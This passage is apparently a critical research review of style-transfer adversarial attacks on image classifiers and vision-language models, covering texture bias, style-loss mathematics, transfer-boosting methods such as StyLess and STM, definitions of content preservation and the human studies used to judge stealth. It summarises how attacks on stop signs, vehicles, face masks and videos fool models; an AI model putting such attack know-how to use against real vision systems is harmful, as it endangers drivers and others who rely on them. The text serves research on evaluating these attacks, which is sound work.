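Models trained on images with captions seem to rely less on texture. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, and of DINOv2, which learns from images alone. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the original mixed images through vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. These models chose the shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time, far above ResNet-50's 22%, but texture still decided between a quarter and a half of the conflicts. Changing only the prompt moved one model's preference for shape from 49% to 72%, so whether a restyled image fools a model may depend on how the question is worded.

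Those models are now old. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including versions of Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven other conflicts, one of which bears on style. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The amplitudes crudely summarize texture, ignoring position, while the phases determine where edges appear. When the researchers combined the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, the four models they report in detail followed the phases more than 99% of the time, and people did so 97.4% of the time.

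So a false texture summary this crude hardly misleads current models, but the researchers did not test a Gram matrix, which is a much richer summary. Another of their tests, which combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another, gives some reason for caution. People chose the label of the photograph that supplied the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, while the four models did so only 42% to 60% of the time. Current models still give fine detail more weight than people do, and much of an image's texture lies in its fine detail.

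Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, think the problem is much worse. They showed 26 vision-language models plain silhouettes and found that accuracy usually fell sharply. GPT-4.1 named 78.97% of Pokémon characters from full-colour pictures but 49.48% from silhouettes. They attribute this to a reliance on texture. But a silhouette also lacks colour, shading and internal edges, so the result shows only that accuracy depends on something inside the outline. The drop was not universal either. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.59% on full-colour pictures and 27.41% on silhouettes, and on a set of thin objects, open-weight models lost only about one percentage point on average.

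Plain image classifiers have changed less. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) introduced a new set of images with conflicting shapes and textures, and standard vision encoders still relied mostly on texture. Adding language guidance during training made them rely more on shape. The evidence supports the first premise fairly well for ordinary classifiers, provided "texture" includes small pieces of shape. The evidence is weaker for current vision-language models, and neither of the 2026 studies of them set texture directly against shape.

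### Style as a distribution of features

The second premise has a precise mathematical form. The proof by Li and colleagues that the style loss compares two collections of feature responses takes only a few steps. At each position *k*, the responses of all the channels form a list of numbers, or vector: $f_k$ for the attacked image and $s_k$ for the style image. Writing out the squared difference between two Gram matrices and regrouping the terms by position gives

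$$\lVert G(F)-G(S)\rVert^2=\sum_{k,m}(f_k\cdot f_m)^2+\sum_{k,m}(s_k\cdot s_m)^2-2\sum_{k,m}(f_k\cdot s_m)^2$$

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The squared dot product is the polynomial kernel, which measures the similarity between two positions. The first sum compares the attacked image with itself, the second the style image with itself, and the third the two images with each other. Apart from a constant, the expression is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. It is small when positions in one image resemble positions in the other about as much as they resemble other positions in their own image.

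The earlier Gram matrix example had the vectors (1, 0) on the left and (2, 1) on the right. Suppose the style image has (0, 1) and (1, 1). The three sums are then 34, 7 and 11, and 34 + 7 − 2×11 = 19. The Gram matrices have the entries 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 2. Their differences are 4, 1, 1 and −1, and the squares of these also add up to 19.

Two different collections can have a style loss of zero. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that this kernel compares only second-order statistics, which are sums of products of two responses. A channel that responds with 5 and 5 has the same Gram entry as one that responds with 1 and 7, because both sets of squares add up to 50. The exact choice of statistics may make little visible difference, since Li and colleagues got comparable pictures from a linear kernel, which matches only the averages.

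Research explaining style transfer doesn't prove anything about attacks, but it suggests why a style-based attack might carry over from one model to another. An ordinary perturbation follows the gradient of one particular network and may depend on that network's quirks. Restyling instead shifts all of an image's features together towards those of another image. A classifier learns to use features as they occur in its training photographs, and classifiers trained on the same photographs probably learn many of the same features. A shift that causes errors in one of them should then cause errors in the others.

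That last step is the weak point, because the style loss matches features in one network, usually VGG-19, and matching them does not guarantee a similar shift in any other network. Ge and colleagues provide some evidence for such a shift. They restyled photographs without using a classifier, yet all six classifiers did badly on them, with accuracies from 11.6% to 49.7%.

They then did roughly the reverse of an attack, adjusting the style-transfer network so that four of the classifiers would label its pictures correctly. Accuracy also rose on the two classifiers they had left out, from 49.7% to 72.5% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and from 11.6% to 27.7% on ResNet-50. Some of the restylings that cause errors in one classifier therefore cause errors in others too, at least when the classifiers are similar, as these two are to networks in the group of four.

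### Style transfer without a stylised image

Style transfer can also help an attack that doesn't rely on a change of style to cause the misclassification or hide the perturbation. StyLess and STM (Style Transfer Method, by Ge and colleagues) restyle images only while computing the perturbation, to make it transfer better to other models. Both produce ordinary perturbations with an L-infinity cap of 16, and the final image keeps its original style.

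Liang and Xiao made copies of the surrogate network that altered the mean and standard deviation of each channel partway through, as AdaIN does, but still labelled the image correctly. As an ordinary attack proceeded, the original network's loss rose much faster than the copies' loss. They infer that the perturbation was coming to depend on the original network's style features, which another network may not share. Their attack, StyLess, therefore adds up gradients from the original and ten restyled copies at every step.

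With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, this raised the success rate of a basic attack from 46.2% to 68.3%. It added less to attacks that were already strong, raising the best combination from 96.2% to 99.2%. The success rate against Google's commercial image-labelling service rose from 75.6% to 85.2%.

These gains fit the idea that networks depend on style, but variety alone might explain much of them. Attackers already knew that computing a perturbation on several networks at once helps it transfer. In one comparison, StyLess raised the success rate of an attack on Inception-v3 from 59.2% to 78.9%, while using three real networks instead of one raised it to 81.0%. One result for ResNet-50 points more specifically to style, because changing only the spread of each channel's responses raised success by around five percentage points, whereas changing only the mean barely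 helped.

In STM, Ge and colleagues make 20 versions of the current image in random styles at each of ten steps, blend each version equally with the original, add noise and average the gradients. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate over seven models was 77.98%, compared with 71.55% for the best rival method. With Inception-v4, the rates were 74.70% and 73.33%.

STM uses style differently from an attack such as AdvCam, as tests of its separate components show. With noise alone, 49.7% of the perturbations computed on Inception-v3 also fooled Inception-v4. Adding plain restyling raised this to 57.8%, although the classifiers correctly labeled only 30.52% of the restyled images. Adjusting the style-transfer network to preserve the labels raised that accuracy to 50.55% and the attack's success rate to 71.9%. Mixing the restyled images with the originals raised accuracy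 to 81.57% and the success rate to 90.8%. An attack that relies on style to cause the error benefits from a style that fools the model by itself, but such a style hinders STM, because a surrogate model that no longer recognizes the object gives misleading gradients.

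## What it means to preserve content

Ge and colleagues used classifiers to check whether their restyled pictures had kept their labels. This suited their purpose of giving a surrogate model useful gradients. But a classifier cannot show that an attack has preserved content, because the attacker wants the classifier to be wrong. When a classifier stops labelling a restyled cat "cat", the new style may have fooled it, or may have damaged the picture so badly that nobody could recognize the cat. Only people can tell which happened, so an attack preserves content if people still give the altered image its original label.

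### A definition in terms of people's labels

Fazlija and colleagues make this precise. Let *h*(*x*) be the label that more human annotators give image *x* than any other. The model's answer is *f*(*x*), and *x′* is the altered image. Two of their conditions concern labels:

$$h(x') = h(x)$$

$$f(x') \neq h(x')$$

The most common human label must be the same before and after the attack, and the model's answer must differ from the label most annotators give the altered image. (A further condition limits how modified the image looks, which is a matter of stealthiness.)

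The second line refers to the altered image, which affects what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an attacker repaints an image of a lemon until 90 out of 100 people call it an orange, and the model also answers "orange". Someone who compared the model's answer only with the original label would record a success. Under the definition, the attack fails both conditions because people have changed their answer and the model agrees with them.

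The definition also assumes that the original image has exactly one correct label and that the model predicts that label before the attack. Without these assumptions, an attacker could fake success by counting photographs that the model already misclassified, as described earlier, or by using photographs with several correct labels. If a picture shows a keyboard in front of a monitor, an attacker can push the model from "keyboard" to "monitor" and claim an error, although both labels are correct. To avoid this in their tests, Fazlija and colleagues selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each show a single ImageNet object.

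The first condition depends only on which label is most common, not on how many people chose it. If 95 out of 100 people recognise a stop sign before the attack and 40 do afterwards, with the other 60 split among a dozen other labels, the condition still holds even though most people no longer recognise the sign. Reporting the share of correct answers as well as the most common label would reveal this drop.

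### Rules that stand in for human judgement

To test whether an image keeps its content, attackers use rules that a computer can check, because they cannot ask a panel of people what the picture shows after each of several hundred optimisation steps. An image can satisfy any of these rules even though its content has been lost.

The usual measure of preserved content is the content loss, the difference between the deep features of the original and restyled images. How strict it is depends on the layers used. Gatys and colleagues used one deep layer, while Cao and colleagues add up the differences over all layers of VGG-19, including early ones that respond to colour and fine texture, so their loss partly penalises the restyling itself. Either way, the loss is a sum over the whole picture, so small details contribute little to it. The deepest convolutional layers of VGG-19 divide a 224 by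 224 image into a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 positions. A lit lamp that strongly affects two of those positions accounts for about 1% of the terms.

*AdvST* (2023), an earlier style-transfer attack, adds an edge loss to keep outlines in place. Luo and colleagues adopt it:

$$L_{edge} = \sum_{c=1}^{3} \lVert S[x'_c] - S[x_c] \rVert_2$$

Here *c* runs over the red, green and blue channels, and *S* is a Laplacian operator, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. The simplest version, for a single row, doubles a pixel's value and subtracts the values on either side. For the row 100, 100, 200, 200, the two middle pixels give −100 and 100, which marks the edge between them. Adding 50 to every value leaves these results unchanged. Luo and colleagues use an operator that covers a wider neighbourhood, but any Laplacian cancels an added constant in this way. An attacker could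 therefore shift the colour of an entire picture without raising the edge loss, but painting harmless cracks on a wall would raise it a great deal.

When Luo and colleagues removed the edge loss, their attack success rate fell from 99% to 73% and LPIPS rose from 0.17 to 0.24 (lower is closer to the original). Such a large drop in success is odd, because removing the edge loss lifts a restriction on the image. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which gives the complete method's SSIM as 0.73 in one place and 0.83 in another. They collected no human labels, so the comparison does not show that the edge loss helps people recognise the object.

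The smoothness term, or total variation, does not involve the original image. Cao and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both square the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises a sharp jump more than a gradual change of the same size. A rise from 100 to 200 adds 10,000 to the term if it happens in one step, but only 1,000 if it happens in ten steps of 10. The term helps suppress speckle, but it works against preserving content because it favours turning a crisp outline into a gradual ramp.

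Confining the attack to a fixed region preserves content much more reliably, because every pixel outside the region stays unchanged. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) alter only the pixels around the border of an image and use the deep-feature difference between the new and old borders as a loss. A strip ten pixels wide, for example, would cover 17% of a 224 by 224 image and leave a central square of 204 by 204 pixels untouched. People will almost certainly recognise an object that sits inside that square. The paper reports a similarity score (SSIM) 8.8% above that of the best earlier border attack. However, the mask does not protect content inside the altered region. When that region is the face of a stop sign, as it may be in AdvCam, only the other loss terms limit changes to the lettering.

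For video, Cao and colleagues add a loss on the consistency of neighbouring frames:

$$L_{temporal} = \frac{1}{HWC}\, O_{i+1} \lVert x^s_{i+1} - W(x^s_i) \rVert^2$$

The operation *W* takes restyled frame *i* and shifts its pixels along the precomputed motion between the two frames. The mask *O* leaves out areas that were hidden a moment earlier, and *HWC* is the number of values in a frame. The loss makes a new texture move with the surface it lies on instead of flickering. This protects some content, since the classifiers label actions such as archery or a haircut, and movement helps identify an action. But the formula compares restyled frames only with each other, so a clip of identical grey frames would have zero loss.

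Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, use no content loss in their texture attack, tAdv, and rely mainly on stopping early to preserve content. They run the optimiser for 14 steps, either once or in three rounds. In the three-round version, they stop after any round that leaves the model more than 90% confident in the target label. They write that the process turns photographs into artistic images if it keeps running. A step count limits the change only loosely, because 14 steps alter an image more when the weight on texture is high or the style image is very different. The 90% threshold doesn't measure whether people can still recognise the subject.

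The last kind of rule brings back a cap on pixel changes, but its effect depends on which image the changes are measured from. Cao and colleagues set the cap at 0.05 of the full range, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale, but they measure from the restyled video, so the cap doesn't limit how much the restyling itself changes. A looser cap reduces the number of queries the attack needs. In one set of tests, a cap of 0.20 cut the average from 65,066 to 6,553. It can also visibly damage the video. Their targeted search starts with a video of the target class and moves towards the restyled one, and at 0.20 the two appear superimposed.

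Luo and colleagues also apply a cap of 16 out of 255, but they describe it inconsistently. Their update formula centres the cap on a fixed image. If that image is the original, the attack can add only a faint trace of the new style. In the text, however, they centre the cap on the altered image, where it would restrict nothing.

### When the texture is the content

All of these rules assume that a picture can be divided into style, which the attacker may change, and content, which must stay the same. Gatys and colleagues defined style as the statistics of a network's features and content as their spatial arrangement. That division depends on the network, whereas people divide a picture according to the question they are answering.

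Adding zebra stripes to a horse in a photograph does not change the correct label if the choices are "animal" and "vehicle". If the choices include both "horse" and "zebra", many people would presumably answer "zebra", although the body, ears and mane are still those of a horse. If most people do, a model that answers "zebra" is right and the attack has failed. If 51 people in 100 still answer "horse", the model's answer is wrong and the same image is an adversarial example.

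In a physical attack, the object remains what it is however people label it. A real horse in a striped rug is still a horse, and a rusty stop sign still legally requires drivers to stop. A restyled image file has no physical object to check against, so annotators' labels are the only way to judge whether its content was preserved.

Whether a change of style preserves an image's content can depend on the labels the researcher chooses. Geirhos and colleagues used 16 broad categories in their experiment, so a cat with elephant skin still counted as a cat. ImageNet has no general "cat" label for house cats, only "tabby", "tiger cat", "Persian cat", "Siamese cat" and "Egyptian cat", and the first two are names for fur patterns. People recognise a Siamese largely by its pale body and dark face, ears and paws. If elephant skin replaced the coat, they could perhaps still guess the breed from the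 build, but nobody could tell whether a cat had been a tabby. A tabby altered this way therefore keeps its label under the 16 categories but loses it under ImageNet's, which the tested model used.

Colour alone can determine the correct label for a fruit. A supermarket scanner that tells bananas from apples should recognise a banana at any stage from green to brown, but for a machine that sorts ripe bananas from unripe ones, turning a green banana yellow changes the correct label even though every outline is intact. The edge loss stays at zero if the colour shift covers the whole picture, and it measures a change only at the fruit's boundary if the shift is limited to the fruit.

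A traffic light is a harder case still because the area that determines the answer is so small. ImageNet uses the label "traffic light" whichever lamps are lit, but a driving system has to know which one is lit. Restyling the housing with rust does not change that. If an attacker alters the image until the red lamp looks dark and the green one looks lit, however, the picture now shows a green light, and a system that reports "green" is correct. This is still a serious attack on the camera or the image file, because the car may drive into a junction, but it does not demonstrate that the model's output differs from what people see in the picture.

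No fixed content loss can guarantee that an altered image keeps its label, because the label set determines which changes matter. Turning the green banana yellow is harmless if the labels are "banana" and "apple", so the attack should be allowed to do it, but it changes the correct label if the labels are "ripe" and "unripe". A loss that does not depend on the label set has the same value for this pair of images in both settings. Any limit on the loss therefore allows the change in both or forbids it in both, and is wrong in one of them. Avoiding this would mean forbidding every change that could affect the label under some label set, which would rule out restyling altogether.

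A more flexible rule has the same difficulty. Bhattad and colleagues also designed cAdv, an attack that changes only colours and is meant to preserve those that people expect to be fixed. Roads, for example, are generally grey, whereas an umbrella can be almost any colour. In a test without this safeguard, the attack turned a grey road blue, and the classifier classified the car on it as a tench, a kind of fish. To find the fixed colours automatically, they use a network that adds colour to greyscale photographs. They divide the picture into eight groups of similar colours and measure how uncertain the network is about each group. Where it is confident, they give it samples of the true colour, and they let the attack change the colours elsewhere.

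This rule is a sensible guide to what looks natural, but it can protect the wrong areas. People may need the colours that vary to identify the label, since a colour that never varies gives no information about it. For example, an apple in a greyscale photograph could be red or green, so the colouring network should be uncertain and the rule would let the attack change the apple's colour. If the labels are varieties of apple or stages of ripeness, that colour is the content the attack should preserve.

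The loss could instead depend on the labels, for example by requiring a second classifier to keep predicting the original label. Ge and colleagues do something similar when they tune their style-transfer network on several classifiers. This method is awkward for an attack because classifiers tend to share weaknesses. The second classifier may misclassify the image along with the first, and the attacker would then discard a good adversarial example. It may also keep predicting "cat" for a picture that people cannot recognise.

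### Why a distant style image makes content harder to keep

When optimisation starts from the original photograph, the content loss is initially zero and the style loss measures how much the photograph differs in style from the style image. The attack can reduce the style loss only by changing the picture, so the choice of style image partly determines how much content is lost, even when every weight stays the same.

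A toy calculation shows how quickly the damage to content can grow as the style image gets further from the original. Suppose a single number describes the image, with the original at 0 and the style image at *d*. The attack chooses a value *x* to minimise the sum of a content loss, *x*², and a style loss, (*x* − *d*)². The minimum is halfway, at *x* = *d*/2. With *d* = 2, each loss ends at 1. With *d* = 4, each ends at 4, so doubling the distance quadruples the content loss. Tripling the weight on content brings the content loss back down to 1, but the style loss then falls only from its starting value of 16 to 9, so the style comes through more weakly.

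Real images give an attack far more room than this. The content loss and the style loss measure different things, so an attack can often change the texture statistics a good deal before the deep features change much. Still, published examples fit the pattern. Bhattad and colleagues altered a photograph of a lighthouse to make a classifier label it "nautilus", a mollusc with a coiled shell. When they took the texture from a random image, or from a random picture of a nautilus, artefacts grew as they raised the weight on texture. When they used the nautilus picture whose features were closest to the lighthouse's, they judged the results photorealistic. Cao and colleagues likewise saw strange colours and textures when they chose style images at random, and blue leaves when they chose them only for the target label.

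These are judgements by eye on a handful of pictures, and they concern how natural the results look, which is not quite the same as whether people can name the subject. They suggest why Bhattad and colleagues could manage without a content loss. A style image that already resembles the photograph leaves the attack little to change, so choosing it well helps preserve the content.

Choosing a style image with similar features does not protect content when people recognise the target class by its texture. For an attack that aims to turn "horse" into "zebra", the nearest image from the target class would be a zebra in a similar pose on similar grass. Its texture would be easy to match, but its stripes would change people's answer as well as the model's. Adding a hint of shell texture to a lighthouse's stonework avoids this risk because people don't identify lighthouses by their surface. An attacker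 who wants to preserve content therefore has reason to avoid target labels that people recognise by texture, even though changing the texture may be the quickest way to make the model predict them.

### Whether anyone has asked people for labels

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, did ask. They showed 2,400 "style-based" adversarial images to paid workers online, three workers per image, and took the majority answer as the label. It matched the true label for 98.7% of the images, which leaves about 31 that did not. For 2,400 images in which the attack changed only fine random detail, the figure was 99.7%. They say that the coarser changes made a few of the style-based pictures unrecognisable. (*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the same figures for what appears to be the same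 study, so it does not count as a second confirmation.)

The result is encouraging, but "style" has another meaning here. Poursaeed and colleagues used StyleGAN, a network that generates pictures from scratch, and altered the internal settings known as its style variables. For bedrooms, some of these settings control the camera's viewpoint, others the furniture, and others colours and materials. The attack uses no reference picture. It also takes small steps and stops as soon as the classifier errs, after about seven steps on average in untargeted attacks. The workers' task was easy because they chose from a list of ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats, so a blurred shape would count as preserved if a cat was the only option it could be.

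In the same paper, the labels are much less secure for an attack on a classifier that sorts faces into male and female. The attack removed some men's beards and made some women's faces more masculine, which changed features that people use to tell men from women. The relabelling study covered only the scenes, cars and cats, so nobody knows how many of the faces kept their labels.

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) describes something close to a relabelling test for painted vehicles. For each camouflage, 106 participants chose between the correct class, six similar classes and "I cannot tell what it is". They recognised the new method's camouflage 49.6% of the time, against 36.6% and 27.4% for two earlier methods. The wording suggests they were identifying the painted pattern, not the car, so the low figures do not mean that half of them failed to see a car.

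There is only indirect evidence of how people label images made by attacks that copy the style of a reference picture. Geirhos and colleagues had people label restyled pictures, but those images were not adversarial, and Kim and colleagues later found that agreement about their shapes was well short of perfect. Duan and colleagues asked people only whether an image was "natural and realistic". Cao and colleagues and Bhattad and colleagues also report judgements of naturalness or realism, and Luo and colleagues report no human study.

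Even Fazlija and colleagues, whose definition puts labels first, asked participants in their main study how modified an image looked. One of the six attacks they tested, ACA, uses an image-generating model. They describe its outputs as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object in an abstract form. Probably not all of those pictures would keep their labels, yet the attack's success rate of 42.8% includes every one that the model got wrong.

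Published success rates for style-transfer attacks are therefore best read as upper limits. AdvCam, for example, succeeded on 122 of 150 photographs, or 81%. If people could no longer name the object in 12 of those 122 images, its success rate under the definition would fall to 73%.

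## What makes a stylised attack stealthy, and how this is measured

A picture can keep its original label and still look tampered with. Everyone would recognise a stop sign painted with purple marbling as a stop sign, but many people would also wonder what had happened to it. Papers on style-transfer attacks call an attack "stealthy" when people are unlikely to notice or suspect it, but the word covers three different things:

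- the change is invisible, even to someone who can compare the image with the original;
- the image looks unedited to someone who sees it on its own;
- the object looks ordinary in the place where people come across it.

The stained stop sign made by Duan and colleagues is stealthy in some senses but not others. Anyone who compared photographs from before and after the attack would see the brown stains at once. Someone who saw only the second photograph would have little reason to suspect editing, and a stained sign is ordinary beside a road. The snow-covered version could look just as unedited, but snow on a real sign would attract attention in July, though not in January.

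The face mask designed by Gong and colleagues is a printed object, so a photograph of someone wearing it shows no signs of editing. A patterned mask was ordinary on a busy street during the pandemic but would be odd on a surgeon in an operating theatre. A coworker who remembered the wearer's plain mask from the day before would notice the change but probably not find it suspicious. An image of an ordinary object can still look edited, for example if the rust on a sign extends past the sign's edge into the sky.

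The kind of stealth an attacker needs depends on who might notice the attack. Cao and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads a banned video past an automatic filter. A human moderator would see that video without its original, so it has to look unedited. A driver sees a physical sign, so it has to look like an ordinary sign. The changes need to be invisible mainly when viewers can compare the image with the original, as with a famous photograph.

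### Asking people about single images and pairs

Duan and colleagues showed 130 people online one attacked image at a time and asked them to label each "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". They used only images on which the attack had succeeded and collected 1,953 choices. People called the AdvCam images natural 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the conventional attack with a cap of 16 and 19.0% for the visible adversarial patch. The question mainly tests whether an image looks unedited, though some people may have taken "natural" to mean that the object looked ordinary.

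AdvCam's lead of 3.4 points over the conventional attack could easily be chance, since each figure has a margin of about 1.5 points. Duan and colleagues claim only that the two are equally stealthy, which the numbers support reasonably well. They report no ratings for unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how close AdvCam comes to looking natural. If people call 82% of ordinary ImageNet photographs natural, AdvCam's images look almost as natural as unaltered ones, but if they call 98% natural, they noticed something wrong in about one AdvCam image in six. The garish patches in the same test may also have made everything else look more natural by contrast.

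The test was fairly easy for AdvCam because each style image came from the same category as the photograph. The study did not include the stained signs, and the claim that their patterns "can hardly be detected by human observers" is based on example pictures.

Bhattad and colleagues tested whether people could spot images altered by their texture attack, tAdv. In tests of several attacks, 598 workers saw an attacked image and an unaltered one together for three seconds, then chose which was realistic. They chose the tAdv image between 40.6% and 43.3% of the time, depending on the attack's settings, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart.

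Bhattad and colleagues reasonably conclude that workers found the task hard, but the workers were not simply guessing. One would expect a score of 43.3% if they spotted the attacked image in about 13% of pairs and guessed in the rest, and a score of 40.6% if they spotted it in about 19%. Each version of the attack received at least 6,000 choices, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap from 50%.

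The study tests whether an attacked image looks unedited, not whether the change is invisible, although workers saw the images side by side. Bhattad and colleagues made 600 different pairs for each attack from 200 attacked images and their originals, so most pairs presumably showed two different subjects. The results by category also suggest this. With one version of tAdv, workers preferred the attacked image 58% of the time for mergansers, a kind of duck, and 25% of the time for photocopiers. They favoured the same categories when a conventional attack had barely changed the images, so their preference for some subjects adds a good deal of noise to the results.

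Bhattad and colleagues also enlarged a conventional attack to test whether texture hides big changes better than noise does. When the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 54 on the 0-to-255 scale, workers chose the conventionally attacked image 35.5% of the time. For the mildest tAdv version, with a largest change of about 50, the figure was 43.3%. This favours texture, but the comparison is uneven because the conventional attack's change over the whole image, measured by the L2 norm, was nearly three times as large.

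### StyleFool and the problem with "no significant difference"

Cao and colleagues recruited 160 people to judge StyleFool and split them into two groups of 80. In the first group, each person watched ten attacked and ten clean videos, one at a time, and rated how natural each looked on a five-point scale. They gave positive ratings to 51% of the attacked videos and 57% of the clean ones. A statistical test on the full set of ratings gave a p-value of 0.07.

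In the other group, each person saw ten attacked videos next to their originals and said which was real. They picked the original 32% of the time and the attacked video 31% of the time. Another 25% of answers were "both real", 4% were "both unreal" and 8% were "unable to judge". People could not tell which video was the original, although the restyling had changed the colours of the whole picture and they could presumably see that the two differed. The near tie between 32% and 31% is better evidence of this than the point Cao and colleagues stress, that 32% is below chance, because 50% is the wrong benchmark when people can decline to choose.

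The naturalness result is weaker than it looks. Cao and colleagues took a p-value of 0.07 as a sign that the attacked videos remained comfortable to watch, since researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. But a p-value of 0.07 means that if people found both kinds of video equally natural, a study would produce a difference at least this large 7% of the time.

But a study can miss a real difference because it is too small. With the same pattern of answers, a tenth as many participants would have given a p-value of about 0.57, and twice as many about 0.01. By the paper's reasoning, the smallest of these studies would be the best evidence that StyleFool is stealthy, and the largest would be evidence that it is not. The attacked videos did score lower, and the study was too small to say confidently whether that was due to chance.

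A later study, *LocalStyleFool* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024), suggests that it was not. It analysed naturalness ratings from 97 people on a scale of 1 to 5. Clean videos averaged 3.60 and StyleFool videos 3.06. The researchers blame StyleFool's restyling of every pixel, which can turn skin green. Their new attack restyles only selected regions, each with a different style image, and its videos averaged 3.45. The researchers had an interest in finding fault with StyleFool, but several of them had also designed it, so they had less reason than most to exaggerate.

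People also compared videos altered by the new attack with clean videos. Only the attacked video looked real to 34.0% of them, and only the clean one to 37.1%. These percentages correspond to 33 and 36 people out of 97, so each person seems to have given a single answer. This is far too little data to show that the two kinds of video look equally real.

### A test designed to show equality

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two things are practically equal. They decide in advance how large a difference would still be negligible, then test whether the true difference is smaller than that. They assume a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out, so a small or careless study can no longer make an attack look stealthy by failing to detect one.

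Fazlija and colleagues built their SCOOTER protocol around such a test. Participants must first pass a colour-vision check with no mistakes on five images, then pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Those who pass rate 106 images one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty of the images are unaltered, 50 come from the attack under test, and six are attention checks. Because the images are assigned at random, a participant may not see both versions of any picture, so the test measures whether an image looks unedited.

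An attack passes if the average rating of its images is within 0.2 points of the average for unaltered photographs. One part of the test must rule out that the photographs score more than 0.2 points higher, and the other that they score more than 0.2 points lower. Fazlija and colleagues chose the margin after seeing how much the ratings of unaltered photographs varied in their first three experiments.

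Six attacks were tested with 346 participants in total. The model under attack had been trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks had to make larger changes.

| Attack | Method | Attack success rate | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | Recolours with a colouring network | 30.8% | 0.9 | −1.7 | 2.6 |
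| NCF | Recolours regions using colours from a photograph collection | 92.2% | 1.0 | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | Alters the image through an image generator | 45.2% | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| AdvPP | Alters the image through an image generator | 8.1% | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| ACA | Alters the image through an image generator | 42.8% | 0.7 | −1.2 | 1.9 |

All six attacks failed, and the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between models, had a gap of about 1.0 but fooled the model on only 3.6% of images.

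SCOOTER provides no direct evidence about style-transfer attacks because none of the seven attacks it tests uses a style image. NCF comes closest, since it borrows realistic colours from other photographs, but it does not copy texture.

It does give a reason to distrust the earlier results. In the study by Bhattad and colleagues, workers chose cAdv images between 42.7% and 47.6% of the time, closer to chance than most versions of tAdv. In SCOOTER, participants rated cAdv images nearly "definitely modified" on average. The more robust model probably explains part of this difference, as Fazlija and colleagues suggest. Their participants also had unlimited time to look and had just practised spotting edits. The tAdv scores might also fall under these conditions, but nobody has tested this.

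Unaltered photographs had an average rating of around 1 when shown alongside four of the attacks, but only 0.6 alongside AdvPP, whose subtler changes seem to have made people suspicious of real photographs too. How real a photograph looks depends partly on the other images in the study, so AdvCam's 80.7% and StyleFool's 51% cannot be compared.

### Does the object look ordinary?

Most studies of painted vehicles measure how natural the vehicle looks, which is closer to what matters for a physical attack. For *CNCA* (2024), a method that generates car camouflage from a text description, participants rated the naturalness of rendered cars from 1 to 5, with a car in normal paint as a control. The new camouflage scored higher than four earlier ones, which the paper attributes to its more artistic pattern. But a car covered in yellow and black graffiti can look natural, as street art, and still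 stand out in a car park.

Participants in the *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* study also rated how natural several camouflages looked. The paper's own camouflage scored 60.4%, and three others scored between 39.6% and 43.4%. These scores rank the attacks but do not show how natural any of them looks compared with an ordinary car.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* includes a user study of how well repainted vehicles match their surroundings. Participants compared several methods and chose the one whose vehicle best matched a reference area of the picture. This identifies the best of the methods compared, but they could all look strange. A vehicle can also match its surroundings without looking ordinary. For example, a car painted to resemble tarmac would match the road very well but look odd to passers-by.

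All these participants were judging pictures and knew it. A driver is not looking for adversarial attacks and may see a sign for a second or two, so the studies may overstate how often people would notice an attack in passing. But a person who passes the same sign every day remembers the original and has many chances to look. None of these studies tested either situation.

### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

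Human studies are slow and cost money, so many papers report SSIM or LPIPS instead. Both scores compare an attacked image with a reference, normally the original. At best they estimate how visible the change would be if the two images were viewed side by side. Neither measures whether the change looks plausible, so realistic rust and purple marbling can get the same score.

SSIM penalises restyling particularly heavily. If a small window of flat paint on a clean sign is given a weathered texture with the same average brightness and a pixel-value standard deviation of 20, the SSIM for that window is about 0.13 with the usual constants, where 1 means identical. An attack meant to make a sign look old will therefore score badly if it does so convincingly.

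The StyleFool results show that a video's similarity to its original has little to do with whether it looks suspicious. Attacked videos had an average SSIM of 0.40 to 0.58 against the originals, depending on the dataset, the model and the kind of attack. Cao and colleagues also compared the first and second frames of the same video and found an average SSIM of only 0.59. By this measure, some attacked videos were about as close to their originals as consecutive frames of ordinary video are to each other, and viewers don't find the change between those frames suspicious.

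StyleFool's SSIM ranking depends on which video is used as the reference. Measured against the original videos, it ranks below three conventional attacks, which scored between 0.67 and 0.80. When Cao and colleagues compared the attacked videos with restyled videos that had not yet been attacked, StyleFool's SSIM rose to between 0.76 and 0.93, which would rank it first. But this higher figure measures only the perturbation added in the final search, which the attack caps anyway, and leaves out the restyling, the part that a viewer is most likely to notice.

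Gong and colleagues build the same comparison into their attack, with a loss that keeps the attacked mask close to the same mask styled without an attack. Their SSIM of about 0.91 presumably uses that reference too. This is a sensible way to keep the perturbation from spoiling the pattern, but the attacked mask can score close to 1 and still attract attention if the pattern itself is conspicuous, such as a row of fluorescent skulls.

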